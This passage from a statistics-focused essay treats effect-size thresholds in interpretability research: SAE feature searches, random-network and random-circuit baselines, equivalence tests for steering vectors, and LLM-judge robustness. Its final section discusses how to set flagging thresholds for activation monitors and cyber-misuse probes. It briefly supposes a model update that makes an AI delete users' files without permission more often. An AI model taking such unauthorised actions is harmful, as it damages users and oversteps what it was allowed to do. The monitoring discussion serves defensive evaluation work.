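The values also depend on which effects the researcher counts. In Bosco and colleagues' data, the middle third runs from 0.18 to 0.39 for correlations between two attitudes, but from 0.10 to 0.24 for correlations between an attitude and a behavior. A correlation of 0.25 is therefore medium between two attitudes but large between an attitude and a behavior. Kraft's median is 0.24 for trials with at most 100 students and 0.03 for trials with more than 2,000.

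The thresholds even depend on how the effect sizes were collected. *Published correlational effect sizes in social and developmental psychology* (2022) compares 12,412 correlations collected by hand with 31,157 extracted by computer. The quartiles were 0.08, 0.17 and 0.33 in the first set, and 0.17, 0.31 and 0.52 in the second. A correlation of 0.31 is therefore just below the top quarter of the first set but at the median of the second.

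### Common effects and important effects

Panzarella, Beribisky and Cribbie (2021), in *Denouncing the use of field-specific effect size distributions to inform magnitude*, see no valid reason to grade results this way. They object first that an effect can be larger than most others in its field without being important. Their example is Success for All, a reading program for schools in poor areas. Its evaluators reported a very large effect by Cohen's standards, but the students made no meaningful academic progress. Lower, field-specific cutoffs would have made the program look even better.

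Their other objection is that publication bias inflates published effects. Suppose every true effect in a field is d = 0.2, every study has 50 people per group, and journals publish only significant results. A study then needs an observed d of about 0.4 to be published. About one in six studies will reach that threshold, and the published effects will average about 0.5. Anyone who built a benchmark from those journals would conclude that a typical effect is 0.5 rather than 0.2.

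A related problem for Kraft's benchmark is how to treat failed programs. A trial comparing two mathematics curricula gives +0.17 or −0.17 depending on which one counts as the treatment, so the signs are partly arbitrary. Many of the other effects are too close to zero to distinguish from chance. In the part of the data that records statistical significance, ignoring signs and keeping only significant results moves the boundaries between thirds from 0.03 and 0.16 to 0.18 and 0.36. Ignoring signs makes sense when neither curriculum is the default, but dropping nonsignificant results is harder to defend, because a school considering a new program needs to know how often such programs achieve nothing. Kraft (2023), in *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most*, reports that 36 percent of the effects are below 0.05 and argues that this failure rate should be central to any interpretation.

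There is a practical reason to offer new benchmarks. Cohen's labels have survived decades of advice to abandon them, and Kraft doubts that anything but a simple alternative will displace them. Kraft's alternative covers only one type of study and one type of outcome, and Kraft combines it with a program's cost and how easily it can expand. It also corrects a misjudgment, since by Cohen's standards a year of school would not reach even a small effect. By fifth grade, students gain about 0.40 standard deviations a year or less, and schooling accounts for around 40 percent of that, or 0.16.

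Panzarella and colleagues agree that it is useful to know how large effects usually are, but they object to treating an effect's rank as a judgment of its importance. Many researchers do this. Of the peer-reviewed articles the team coded that cited such benchmarks, 323 (62.5 percent) used the published cutoffs to grade their own results. Researchers could avoid much of the confusion by reporting the rank itself, such as "larger than 70 percent of effects in comparable trials," which is harder to mistake for "important" than "large" is.

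### What a table for interpretability would contain

Interpretability papers often report features that researchers chose because their d was high, whereas an education trial usually tests a program chosen beforehand. The top 100 features in the reasoning study by Ma and colleagues averaged a d of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, but each average came from the highest of at least 16,384 values. A table built from such results would mostly reflect the size of the search. A bigger SAE could raise the typical value without making any mechanism easier to find.

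The values would also be hard to compare. *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) studied diffusion language models, which produce all the words of a text in parallel and refine them over many steps. For each direction of a contrast, such as positive versus negative reviews, the study kept the 50 features with the highest d at each layer. It measured d on texts with varying shares of the words hidden, while Ma and colleagues used intact passages. Even within this study, topic features had a d two to three times as high as sentiment features in all four models. A cutoff taken from the combined list would favor topic features for reasons unrelated to how well anyone understood them.

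Zhou and colleagues measured how much steering each attribute needed instead of relying on d, because they found that the relation between a feature's d and the change in the output was nonlinear and differed between models.

A better table would include every feature, not just those with the largest effects. Researchers could compute d for all the features of a public SAE on many arbitrary pairs of text collections (legal and medical, old and new, British and American) and publish the full distribution. Someone who found a feature with d = 0.8 on reasoning text could then see how often an arbitrary pair produces a feature that strong. Researchers would have to redo the table for each new model, but that takes only computing time, whereas Kraft had to rely on hundreds of completed trials.

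### Comparing with a random network

Researchers can't tell from an effect's rank among published effects whether the whole field is measuring the wrong thing. To check that, they need a *null comparison*, the same measurement made where the claimed mechanism cannot exist. *Interpreting the magnitude of predictor effect sizes*, a commentary on hiring tests, recommends that employers use a simple version and compare a test with random hiring.

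Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this idea to SAEs. They trained SAEs on open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights, which have learned nothing about language.

They then scored the features with a common automatic method. A language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes an explanation, such as "the word *river*". A language model then uses the explanation to judge whether marked tokens in a text activate the feature. The AUC of these judgments is the feature's score. The scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model tested, but the random versions scored lower in the smallest models.

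The method was still measuring something, because scores fell to near chance in a control by Heap and colleagues in which a word entered the trained network as a new list of random numbers each time it occurred. In the networks with random weights, "river" always enters as the same list of numbers, so later layers contain a recognizable trace of it. An SAE can find that trace, and "the word *river*" is then a correct explanation, but it isn't evidence that the network learned anything about rivers. In this setting, a fixed minimum score low enough for most of the trained model's features to pass would also admit most features of the random one.

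Another measure did separate the two. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely a feature's activity spreads over different tokens, using entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on token i, and the logarithm is base 2, so entropy is measured in bits. A feature that responds only to "river" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In random models it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way. Entropy was also high in the control with fresh random numbers, so high entropy does not prove that a feature is abstract.

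Heap and colleagues tested one family of models and do not claim that SAEs find nothing of value in trained networks. Earlier studies of one-layer transformers and models trained on chess found clear differences between trained and random networks. Researchers therefore have to run this check in each new setting instead of assuming that a score will pass or fail.

### Choosing what to randomize

A random network tests only one rival explanation. Other claims need other comparisons:

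| What the researcher randomizes | Rival explanation under test |
|---|---|
| The network's weights | The structure comes from the text or the architecture, not from training |
| The steering direction | Any push of the same strength would change the behavior |
| The components in a circuit | Any set of the same size would recover as much |
| The labels on the texts | The feature came out on top by luck |

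To test a claim that steering along a direction increases refusals, a researcher draws a random direction, scales it to the same length, and adds it at the same layer and tokens. If refusals rise just as much, the content of the original direction was irrelevant. A random direction is easy to beat, though, because adding it barely changes the activations along any direction the model uses. In a space with n dimensions, its cosine with any given direction is typically about 1/√n, which is about 0.02 for activations with 2,304 dimensions. A fairer comparison is the direction of another feature that is active on the same prompt. Nourbakhsh and colleagues used randomly chosen active features as the comparison when they tested features that predict errors.

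For circuits, the researcher draws many random sets of components of the same size and type and counts how many do at least as well as the proposed circuit. If b of B random sets do, then

p = (b + 1) / (B + 1)

A circuit that beats every random set gets the lowest possible p-value, which is 0.05 with 19 sets and 0.001 with 999. Beating every set is far stricter than Mechanistic Validity's requirement of one standard deviation above the random average.

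A null comparison helps only if it could reproduce the rival explanation. Shuffling the labels would not have exposed the phrase detectors in the reasoning study, because they do separate the two collections of text. Comparison with a random network might have exposed them, because a random network's features tend to respond to single tokens. Running the same ranking on a randomized copy of the model would show how high a d such features can reach without any learning. A feature in the trained model would then have to exceed that value, regardless of how its d is classified under Cohen's labels.

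### Ranking methods on shared tasks

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a public benchmark for interpretability methods that includes random circuits. Its tasks are completing a sentence with the missing name, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colors, and grade-school science questions. Everyone uses the same altered prompts for patching, and a private test set makes it harder to tune a method to the answers.

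The benchmark scores a circuit C with a version of the recovery fraction:

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

Here m is a logit difference, N is the full network, and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. A method has to produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the network's connections to all of them. One of the two final scores is the area between the resulting curve and a perfect recovery of 1, so the best score is 0. This score also penalizes circuits that overshoot, as in the 150 percent recovery described earlier.

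Readers need a null comparison to tell whether 0.75 is a good score. Suppose a method's circuits recover nothing until they contain half of the connections, and recovery then rises in a straight line to 1. The area between the recovery curve and full recovery is 0.5 for the first half and 0.25 for the second, or 0.75 in total. Random circuits scored about as badly, between 0.68 and 0.75. On the missing-name task in one Llama model, the best method scored 0.00. A method that selects connections because two activations are similar, without testing the connections' effects, scored 0.84, which is worse than random.

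The best achievable score varied between tasks. On the harder science questions, the best method scored 0.18 and random circuits scored 0.74. Under a fixed requirement of 0.10 or lower, every method would have failed on those questions, but several would have passed on the missing-name task.

The other half of the benchmark tests whether a method can find a particular variable inside a network. To add 17 and 25, for example, a model might compute a carried 1. The researcher replaces the features thought to contain the carry with their values from 30 + 47, where nothing carries. If those features do contain the carry, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. In the Llama model, averaged over layers, the answers matched such predictions 52 percent of the time when researchers replaced selected neurons, 41 percent for selected SAE features, and 35 percent for the whole activation. SAE features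 did no better than neurons on the other tasks either, and Mueller and colleagues conclude the same about the benchmark as a whole.

This ranking is useful evidence about methods, but it does not show that the top method is good enough. In a Gemma model, every method performed at chance on the carry, including the one ranked first. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that competition submissions improved on the original results for locating variables, especially when they used nonlinear methods. Comparison with a random network is more important for more flexible methods, because a sufficiently flexible method may compute the carry from the digits itself instead of finding it in the network.

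### Testing 16,384 features at once

Some thresholds follow from arithmetic. Suppose a researcher compares two collections of text on all 16,384 features of an SAE, and none of the features truly differs between them. About 819 features will still look significant at the usual criterion of p < 0.05, and about 164 will at p < 0.01.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the criterion by the number of tests:

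0.05 / 16,384 ≈ 0.000003

A feature then has to differ by about 4.7 standard errors instead of 1.96. What this means for d depends on the number of passages, if we treat the features as independent and their averages as following bell curves:

| Passages per group | Lowest significant d, one feature | Typical highest d among 16,384 features with no real difference | Lowest significant d after correction |
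|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| 5,000 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

A search with 50 passages per group can be expected to produce a "large" effect by Cohen's labels even when there is no real effect, but with 5,000 per group, a d of 0.1 is very unlikely to occur by chance. Searching all 26 layers of a model would raise the number of tests to 425,984, but with 1,000 passages per group, the required d would rise only from 0.21 to 0.24. Zhou and colleagues corrected for the number of tests before they ranked features by d.

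Researchers who only want a list of leads can limit the share of false ones instead of trying to exclude them all. If 1,000 features pass at p < 0.001, at most about 16 of them, or 1.6 percent, should have passed by chance.

Real features are not independent, and their activations are not bell-shaped because many features are inactive on most text. The researcher can deal with both problems by randomly reassigning the passages to the two groups, computing d for every feature, and recording the highest value. After 1,000 repetitions, the cutoff is the value that only 5 percent of these maxima exceed. Passages that share a template must be reassigned together.

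None of this protects against a misleading contrast, such as the difference in stock phrases in the reasoning study.

### Five sigma and 5 in 100 million

Two sciences have fixed thresholds with a sound basis. Particle physicists usually announce a discovery only at five sigma, a signal so strong that known processes alone would produce it about once in 3.5 million tries. The threshold is this strict partly because physicists search many places. If a new particle could show up at any of 100 independent masses, a three-sigma bump would appear somewhere by chance in about 13 percent of searches, and a five-sigma bump in about one in 35,000.

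Geneticists who scan the whole genome for variants linked to a disease require p < 0.00000005, which is 0.05 divided by a million. People carry many more than a million variants, but neighboring ones tend to be inherited together, so a scan of common variants in people of European ancestry amounts to roughly a million independent tests. The threshold replaced looser practices that had produced many links later studies could not confirm. In populations of African ancestry, neighboring variants are less often inherited together, so the number of independent tests is higher and the threshold should be stricter.

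Both thresholds are based on the number of chances for error in a search, which is similar for every laboratory doing the same search. Interpretability researchers have no such shared number, because the builder of an SAE decides whether it has 16,384 features or 65,536. A fixed threshold would still be reasonable for a single public SAE, and its builders could publish the threshold with the features.

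Even these thresholds reduce only the risk of a chance result. In 2011 physicists reported, at about six sigma, neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, but the main cause was a badly connected fiber-optic cable. In genetics, a variant that passes the threshold is often just near the one that affects the disease. Similarly, an SAE feature may only accompany the computation a researcher is looking for.

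The thresholds also concern certainty rather than effect size, because a sigma here is a standard error. Five sigma corresponds to a d of about 0.22 with 1,000 passages per group, but only about 0.022 with 100,000.

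## The smallest effect that would matter

With enough text, even a tiny difference can pass a five-sigma test. Researchers should therefore also set a *smallest effect of interest*, the smallest effect that would matter for a stated purpose, before they see the data.

Suppose a company edits a model's activations to make it comply with fewer harmful requests. The original model complies with 10 percent of them, and the company tests each version on 1,000 requests. Four different numbers might then seem relevant:

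| Quantity | Fall in compliance | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest effect of interest | 3 points | The company thinks a smaller fall would not justify the damage to ordinary answers |
| Expected effect | 5 points | Earlier tests of similar edits |
| Smallest detectable effect | 2.5 points | The number of requests |
| Cohen's "small" effect for proportions | 5.2 points | Convention |

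The smallest detectable effect here is the smallest observed fall that would be statistically significant. With 10,000 requests per version, it would drop to about 0.8 percentage points, but the company would still need a fall of 3 points. The expected fall of 5 points would halve the number of harmful answers, yet it is below Cohen's cutoff for a small effect.

Researchers often plan a study around the effect they expect, which they tend to overestimate. Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, warn that Cohen's labels can be "wildly optimistic" and that pilot studies are usually too noisy to help. In their example pilot study, 94 of 100 treated patients survive, compared with 90 of 100 untreated patients, a gain of 4 percentage points with a standard error of 4. If the true gain is 1 point, researchers who plan around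 4 will recruit a sixteenth of the patients they need.

Gelman and colleagues suggest starting with X, the effect when a treatment works as intended. If individual effects range from about 0 to X, they average X/2. If the treatment also does nothing for half the people, the overall average is X/4. In marketing, where people ignore most messages, 90 percent of people might be unaffected, which gives an average of X/20.

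The same reasoning applies to prompts. If ablating a head lowers the logit difference by 2 when the head is fully engaged, and half the prompts don't use the head, a reasonable guess for the average effect is 0.5. Interpretability researchers can often measure the effect on every prompt instead of guessing. Either way, they still don't know whether an effect of 0.5 logits matters.

### Ways to set it

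When studying effects on people, researchers can ask them what they notice. In *Using Anchor-Based Methods to Determine the Smallest Effect Size of Interest* (Anvari and Lakens, 2021), 775 people rated their mood on five-point scales twice, a few days apart, and then said whether it had changed. Ratings drifted down even among people who reported no change, so the study used that group as the baseline. Relative to it, ratings rose by 0.26 points among people who felt "a little more positive" and fell by 0.39 among those who felt "a little less positive". Anvari and Lakens warn against simply reusing these numbers in other studies.

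A developer who steers a chatbot to sound warmer could run a similar test on its users. The method is unsuitable for harms that users can't notice, such as a slight bias in medical advice.

A theory can also imply a minimum effect size. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a textbook chapter by Daniël Lakens, describes a study of whether women's faces redden during the fertile phase of their cycle as a signal to men. Their faces did redden, but not enough for men to see it, so the hypothesis failed even though the effect was real. Claims about circuits can fail in the same way. If GPT-2 Small needed its name mover heads to pick the right name, ablating them would remove nearly all of its preference for that name. Wang and colleagues found that the preference fell by only 5 percent, which refutes the claim that the model needs these heads.

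Costs can also supply a threshold. Suppose a program that keeps people from touching their eyes costs $20 per person a year, and people would pay $40 to avoid a day of eye irritation. To be worth its cost, the program has to prevent at least half a day of irritation per person each year. When a threshold must balance false alarms against misses, the calculation uses expected loss, which weights the harm from each error by its probability.

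Davis-Stober, Dana and colleagues (2023), in *Better Accuracy for Better Science*, propose a threshold based on accuracy. They imagine a laboratory whose software decides by coin flip which group to label "treatment", so that the direction of every reported effect is random. With n people per group and a true effect of d, the mean squared error of this laboratory's estimates is larger than an ordinary laboratory's by a factor of

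1 + nd²/2

Davis-Stober and colleagues ask for a factor of at least 3, a value they call somewhat arbitrary. d must then be at least 2/√n, which is 0.2 with 100 prompts per group and 0.02 with 10,000. The rule helps researchers judge whether they have enough data to trust an estimate, but not whether the effect matters, because they can lower the threshold by collecting more prompts.

### Two tests

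Once researchers have a threshold, they can compare the whole confidence interval with it. In a *minimum-effect test*, they conclude that an effect is large enough to matter if the entire interval lies beyond the threshold. In an *equivalence test*, they conclude that it is too small to matter if the entire interval lies between a lower and an upper bound. The company's threshold of 3 points would give these results for three different edits, each tested on 1,000 requests:

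| Compliance after the edit | Fall | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 points | 3.1 to 6.9 | Large enough to matter |
| 6% | 4 points | 2.0 to 6.0 | Inconclusive |
| 9.5% | 0.5 points | −1.7 to 2.7 | Too small to matter |

The second edit's effect is statistically significant, and the estimated fall exceeds 3 points. The result is still inconclusive, because the true fall could easily be 2 points.

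The intervals are 90 percent rather than 95 percent because an equivalence test is two one-sided tests, one against each bound, each with a 5 percent error rate. A 90 percent interval also suits a minimum-effect test in one direction, like the company's. Riesthuis and Cribbie (2025), in *When are scientific findings deemed practically or theoretically relevant*, recommend a 95 percent interval if effects in either direction would count.

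A nonsignificant result can't replace an equivalence test. In an example from Lakens's chapter, researchers tire people by having them carry heavy boxes, and want to show that this didn't change their mood. The mood ratings of the two groups differ by 0.32 points, with p = 0.42. But with 15 people per group, the 90 percent confidence interval runs from −0.99 to 0.35, so the researchers can't rule out a drop of more than half a point, which they would consider meaningful. With 200 people per group and the same averages, the interval would run from −0.50 to −0.14. The difference would then be statistically significant but too small to matter, because the interval would fall just inside the bounds of ±0.5.

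Lakens recommends setting bounds in raw units. A researcher who sets them in standard deviations has to convert them using the sample's standard deviation, which biases the test. In interpretability, the conversion would also make the bounds depend on the choice of prompts.

### A fixed limit for generic medicines

Drug regulators use equivalence tests with fixed bounds. Before approving a generic pill, they usually want evidence that it delivers about as much of the drug into the blood as the original. Researchers give both versions to volunteers and measure total exposure to the drug and its peak concentration. For each measure, the 90 percent confidence interval for the ratio of generic to original must lie between 0.80 and 1.25. These bounds are symmetric for ratios because 0.80 is 1/1.25.

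A generic drug with a ratio of 0.93 and an interval of 0.88 to 0.98 passes, even though it differs significantly from the original. Another with a ratio of 0.88 and an interval of 0.78 to 0.99 fails, even though its estimate is within the bounds.

The bounds reflect a medical judgment that a difference in exposure of up to 20 percent is harmless for most drugs. Regulators adjust them when that judgment doesn't hold. European regulators, for example, narrow the range to 0.90–1.11 for drugs whose effective dose is close to a toxic one. The same bounds can work for many drugs because the studies measure the same quantities for the same purpose.

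### When two steering vectors are equivalent

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) uses Cohen's cutoff to argue that many different steering vectors do the same thing. The argument starts from the approximation that steering with a vector v at a low strength α changes the logits by about αJv, where the matrix J describes how strongly each direction affects them. If some direction v₀ has no effect, so that Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ produce the same output, and nobody could tell from the output alone which of the two represents, say, formality.

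To test this, Venkatesh and Kurapath steered a Llama and a Qwen model toward five traits, with and without a random direction added at right angles to the steering vector v. Classifiers scored the outputs for 100 prompts. They counted |d| below 0.2 as behavioral equivalence, and the average |d| values over ten random directions were between 0.06 and 0.19.

These numbers are compatible with equivalence but do not establish it. If we treat the two sets of 100 outputs as independent, the 90 percent interval for d extends about 0.23 on either side of the estimate, so even an observed d of 0 would fail an equivalence test with bounds of ±0.2. Using the same prompts for both vectors narrows the interval, by an amount that depends on how closely the scores agree. Still, chance alone would produce an average |d| of about 0.11 between independent sets, so the true differences in these scores may well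 be tiny.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also did not apply their cutoff consistently. In a test with 50 random directions, three of the ten averages were between 0.24 and 0.29, which they describe as still within the small-effect range. When they tried different kinds of prompts, d reached about 0.7 for two traits. They attribute this to noisier classifier scores, but noise increases the standard deviation and so tends to lower d.

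Their measurements of the logits are harder to reconcile with equivalence. Adding the random direction moved the logits 85 to 105 percent as far as steering with v had in the Qwen model, and 54 to 84 percent as far in the Llama model. Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that replacing v with a random vector moved the logits even further. But replacing v both removes its effect and adds the random vector's. If the two effects on the logits are equal in size and at right angles, the combined change is √2 times as long as either alone, so adding a random direction should move the logits about 71 percent as far as replacing v does. The Qwen ratios were 67 to 73 percent. The random directions evidently affected the output in ways that the trait classifiers mostly missed.

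The right bounds depend on what someone wants to conclude. Suppose a developer cares only about making answers formal, steering raises the formality score by 0.30, and a difference of 0.03 between vectors would be unimportant. To show that two vectors are equivalent, the 90 percent interval for their difference has to lie within ±0.03. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.2 across prompts, the developer needs about 480 prompts for a 90 percent chance of showing equivalence when the vectors have the same average effect. The bounds also have to be small compared with the effect of steering, or two vectors that do nothing would pass.

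Venkatesh and Kurapath make the stronger claim that outputs can't distinguish the vectors. Similar scores on one trait can't support that claim, which would require bounds on the model's full output probabilities. The Qwen results suggest that random directions would fail such a test. The mathematical argument still applies to any direction that really leaves the output unchanged.

### A threshold chosen after the first results

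Interpretability researchers often use language models as judges, as in the study where Gemini decided whether features tracked reasoning. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested whether 25 such judges change their verdicts when someone rewords the instructions, for example by asking whether a statement is "accurate" instead of "factually correct". Because a judge may contradict itself even on identical prompts, they measured

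change = agreement across two wordings − agreement across two runs of one wording

They declared any change smaller than 0.02, or one verdict in 50, too small to matter in practice. They also explain that testing against zero would be pointless here because two wordings almost always produce at least slightly different answers, and a large enough sample will make any such difference statistically significant.

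Rewording reduced agreement by 0.181 on average when judges rated the coherence of summaries, 0.057 for factual accuracy, 0.045 for choosing the better response and 0.034 for choosing the more relevant passage. All four losses differed significantly from zero. Only the losses for coherence and factual accuracy significantly exceeded 0.02 in a minimum-effect test that accounted for similarities between models from the same developer and for the number of tests.

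Bellibatlu and colleagues admit that they set the threshold after seeing the first judge's results. Going by their published averages and standard errors, all four tasks would have passed at 0.01, but only coherence would have passed at 0.03. Readers can't rule out that the early results influenced the choice of threshold, but the admission lets them take this into account. Many researchers tell readers less about how they chose a threshold. Riesthuis and Cribbie cite a review of 122 psychology studies that used equivalence tests, of which only 23 justified their bounds.

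Bellibatlu and colleagues could assess 24 judges on relevance, and for 9 of them the estimated change from rewording was within 0.02 of zero. They don't conclude that rewording is harmless for those 9, because for 13 of the 24 the sample was too small to reliably detect an effect as large as the one observed.

### Checking results as they arrive

Researchers who set a threshold in advance can still reach a wrong conclusion if they check the interval after every batch of prompts and stop as soon as it clears the threshold. An ordinary 95 percent interval is valid for a single check, and the chance that at least one interval misses the true value grows as they check more often.

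Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, offers a method for this situation. The researcher first states the *estimand*, which is the quantity the experiment should estimate:

θ = E[Y(X, I)]

Here X is an input drawn from a stated collection, I is an intervention drawn from a stated distribution, and Y is a score between 0 and 1. For a circuit, Y can be the recovery fraction, clipped to that range. θ is the average of Y over all such inputs and interventions.

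The method then computes a new interval after each sample. Together these intervals form a *confidence sequence*, and the probability that *all* of them contain θ is at least 95 percent. The researcher can therefore run a minimum-effect test by checking the interval after every sample and stopping as soon as its lower end reaches the threshold.

One way to build the intervals uses imaginary bets. For each candidate value of θ, a gambler bets against that value at odds that would be fair if it were correct. If it is correct, the gambler has at most a 5 percent chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by 20, so the researcher discards any value against which the gambler reaches that multiple. When the scores vary little, this method rules out wrong values quickly.

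Asiaee tested this on circuits for the missing-name task in GPT-2 Small. A 13-head circuit had an average recovery of 0.972, and the betting method confirmed that it was at least 0.90 after 102 samples. A simpler confidence sequence, based on Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores how much the scores vary, needed 1,875. Asiaee reports that betting needed 10 to 30 times fewer samples across the experiments, but this is relative to another method that allows monitoring. If a researcher fixed the sample size in advance and looked only once, Hoeffding's inequality would require about 360 samples for the same conclusion, or about 3.5 times as many as betting.

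The guarantee covers only the stated inputs, interventions and score. In an experiment on a small image classifier, Asiaee swapped internal units between images and checked whether a compressed version still agreed with the original. Agreement was 99 percent when each unit had a 10 percent chance of being swapped, but fell to 69 percent when the chance was 50 percent. Clipping scores at 100 percent can also hide failures, since a circuit with 150 percent recovery gets the same score as a perfect one.

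Asiaee acknowledges that the method can't show whether the chosen score captures the mechanism. Someone also has to justify the threshold. A three-head circuit passed the 0.90 cutoff after 110 samples, almost as quickly as the 13-head circuit, so the cutoff gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

### If nobody knows what effect matters

Interpretability researchers may object that nobody knows how large an effect must be to matter for a mechanism. Clinical researchers can ask patients whether they feel better, but interpretability researchers have no similar way to judge whether a change of 0.3 logits matters. Lakens concedes in another chapter, *Sample Size Justification*, that setting a threshold is hard when theories are undeveloped or applications are remote.

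Choosing the smallest effect that would matter may be easier than researchers assume. In *Determining the Smallest Effect Size of Interest*, Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues (2026) gave 57 memory researchers materials for choosing a threshold, and most of them set one. But this doesn't show that they chose well, and memory researchers can draw on practical uses of their work, such as eyewitness testimony.

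Where the objection does hold, the study is exploratory, and the researcher should make weaker claims. Daniel Nettle, in a textbook section also called *Sample size justification*, considers it fine to call a study exploratory and say you have no idea what effects to expect. The researcher can then report the raw effect with its interval and propose further tests. But claiming that a component is important, that an ablation made no real difference, or that two vectors are equivalent requires deciding how large an effect has to be to matter.

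Anyone repeating a study can set a provisional cutoff based on the original study's sample size. The psychologist Uri Simonsohn proposed using the effect that the original study had only a one-in-three chance of detecting. If the new study can rule out effects that large, the original was too small to provide good evidence for whatever effect remains. The cutoff is a d of 0.40 for an original study with 30 people per group, but about 0.07 for one with 1,000 passages per group, which may be far smaller than any effect worth detecting.

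For some claims about behavior, the model's logits determine the threshold. Suppose a model always picks the token with the highest logit, and one of two answers has a logit 0.3 higher than the other. An ablation changes the model's choice between them only if it lowers that difference by more than 0.3. If the difference is 3.56, the ablation has to lower it by more than 3.56. A researcher who wants to know how often an ablation changes the model's answer can compare the effect on each prompt with the original difference on that prompt, and doesn't need to decide how many logits matter in general.

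## Setting a threshold from the costs of error

Researchers who know what size of effect matters may still have to act on a measurement that could be wrong. For example, a monitor that reads a model's activations has to either flag each conversation or let it pass. The best threshold for flagging depends on how bad false alarms and missed problems are, and on how often real problems occur.

### The basic rule

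Suppose a conversation has probability p of being a real problem. A false alarm costs F and a miss costs M. Raising the alarm has an expected loss of (1 − p)F, because the alarm is a mistake only if nothing is wrong. Staying silent has an expected loss of pM. The alarm is the better choice when pM is larger than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should raise the alarm whenever p is above 1 percent. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the same rule for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. The harm from each error doesn't have to be measured in money, since only the ratio matters.

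A probe's score is often not a probability, so someone has to convert it, and the base rate enters at this step:

odds of a problem, given the score = odds before seeing the score × likelihood ratio

A score's likelihood ratio is how many times more common that score is among problem conversations than among harmless ones. If half of all conversations are problems, a score with a likelihood ratio of 100 means a 99 percent chance of a problem. If only one in 10,000 is a problem, the same score means a chance of about 1 percent.

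### From d to detection rates

Cohen's d can be converted into a detection rate if the scores of harmless and harmful conversations follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation. A false-alarm rate of 1 percent puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless average. The detector then catches a share Φ(d − 2.33) of the harmful conversations, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

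| d | AUC | Real problems caught at a 1% false-alarm rate | False alarms per real problem caught, if 1 in 100 is real | The same, if 1 in 10,000 is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 2% | 59 | 6,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 3% | 29 | 2,900 |
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 6% | 16 | 1,600 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 37% | 2.7 | 270 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 75% | 1.3 | 133 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 95% | 1.0 | 105 |

With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, a detector with a "large" d of 0.8 misses 94 percent of the real problems. A detector with a d of 3 catches three-quarters of them, but if only one conversation in 10,000 is a real problem, it still produces about 133 false alarms for each one it catches. Raising d further hardly helps at that false-alarm rate, because even a detector that caught every real problem would also flag about 100 of the 9,999 harmless conversations. Reducing false alarms much below 100 per real problem caught requires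 a lower false-alarm rate.

Whether 133 false alarms per real problem is too many depends on what an alarm does. That many would be intolerable if each one locked a customer's account, but could be fine if each only triggered a second check that used more resources. If that check confirmed 90 percent of the real problems and wrongly confirmed 1 percent of the false alarms, 1.5 false alarms would remain for each confirmed real problem. Anthropic reported in 2025 that probes work well as the first stage of such a pipeline because they add almost no computation.

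### A small effect that does a lot of harm

Cohen's labels can also make a rare but serious harm look trivial, as they did with the benefit of aspirin. Suppose an update to a model raises the share of uses in which it deletes a user's files without permission from 0.1 percent to 0.5 percent. By Cohen's measure for proportions, the effect is

h = 2 arcsin √0.005 − 2 arcsin √0.001 ≈ 0.08

This is less than half of his cutoff for a small effect, but the update adds 4,000 deletions per million uses. If each deletion costs $100 to repair, the damage is $400,000.

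A rise from 40 to 44 percent also has an h of about 0.08, but it adds 40,000 deletions per million uses. Cohen designed h so that equal values are about equally easy to detect with the same sample size. That helps in planning a study, but equal values of h can correspond to very different total losses, even when every deletion is equally harmful.

### Probes with a stated false-alarm rate

Several recent papers on probes for harmful requests report how the probe performs at a stated threshold. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a small network to read the activations of Beam, a language model from the company Reflection AI, and to score every token for signs of a cyberattack. They chose thresholds that flagged at most 1 or 5 percent of the harmless conversations in a validation set, and then tested the probe on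 new conversations. They also scored single passages, each containing one request, action or explanation:

| Setting | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Harmful passages flagged | Harmless passages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80.2% | 0.98% | 65.0% | 1.59% |
| 5% | 94.1% | 5.44% | 93.1% | 10.83% |

Under the bell-curve assumption, the results for conversations correspond to a d of about 3.2 at both settings, and those for passages to a d of 2.5 to 2.7. A reader who saw only "d = 3.2" would not know whether it applied to conversations or passages, and would have to rely on the same assumption to estimate how many alarms to expect.

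The paper's headline result counts detections by passage but false alarms by conversation. The probe detects 93.1 percent of harmful passages when calibrated to flag at most 5 percent of harmless conversations, but it flagged about 11 percent of harmless passages. Some of those flags may not have been mistakes, because many of the supposedly harmless passages it flagged in harmful conversations looked harmful when the researchers read them.

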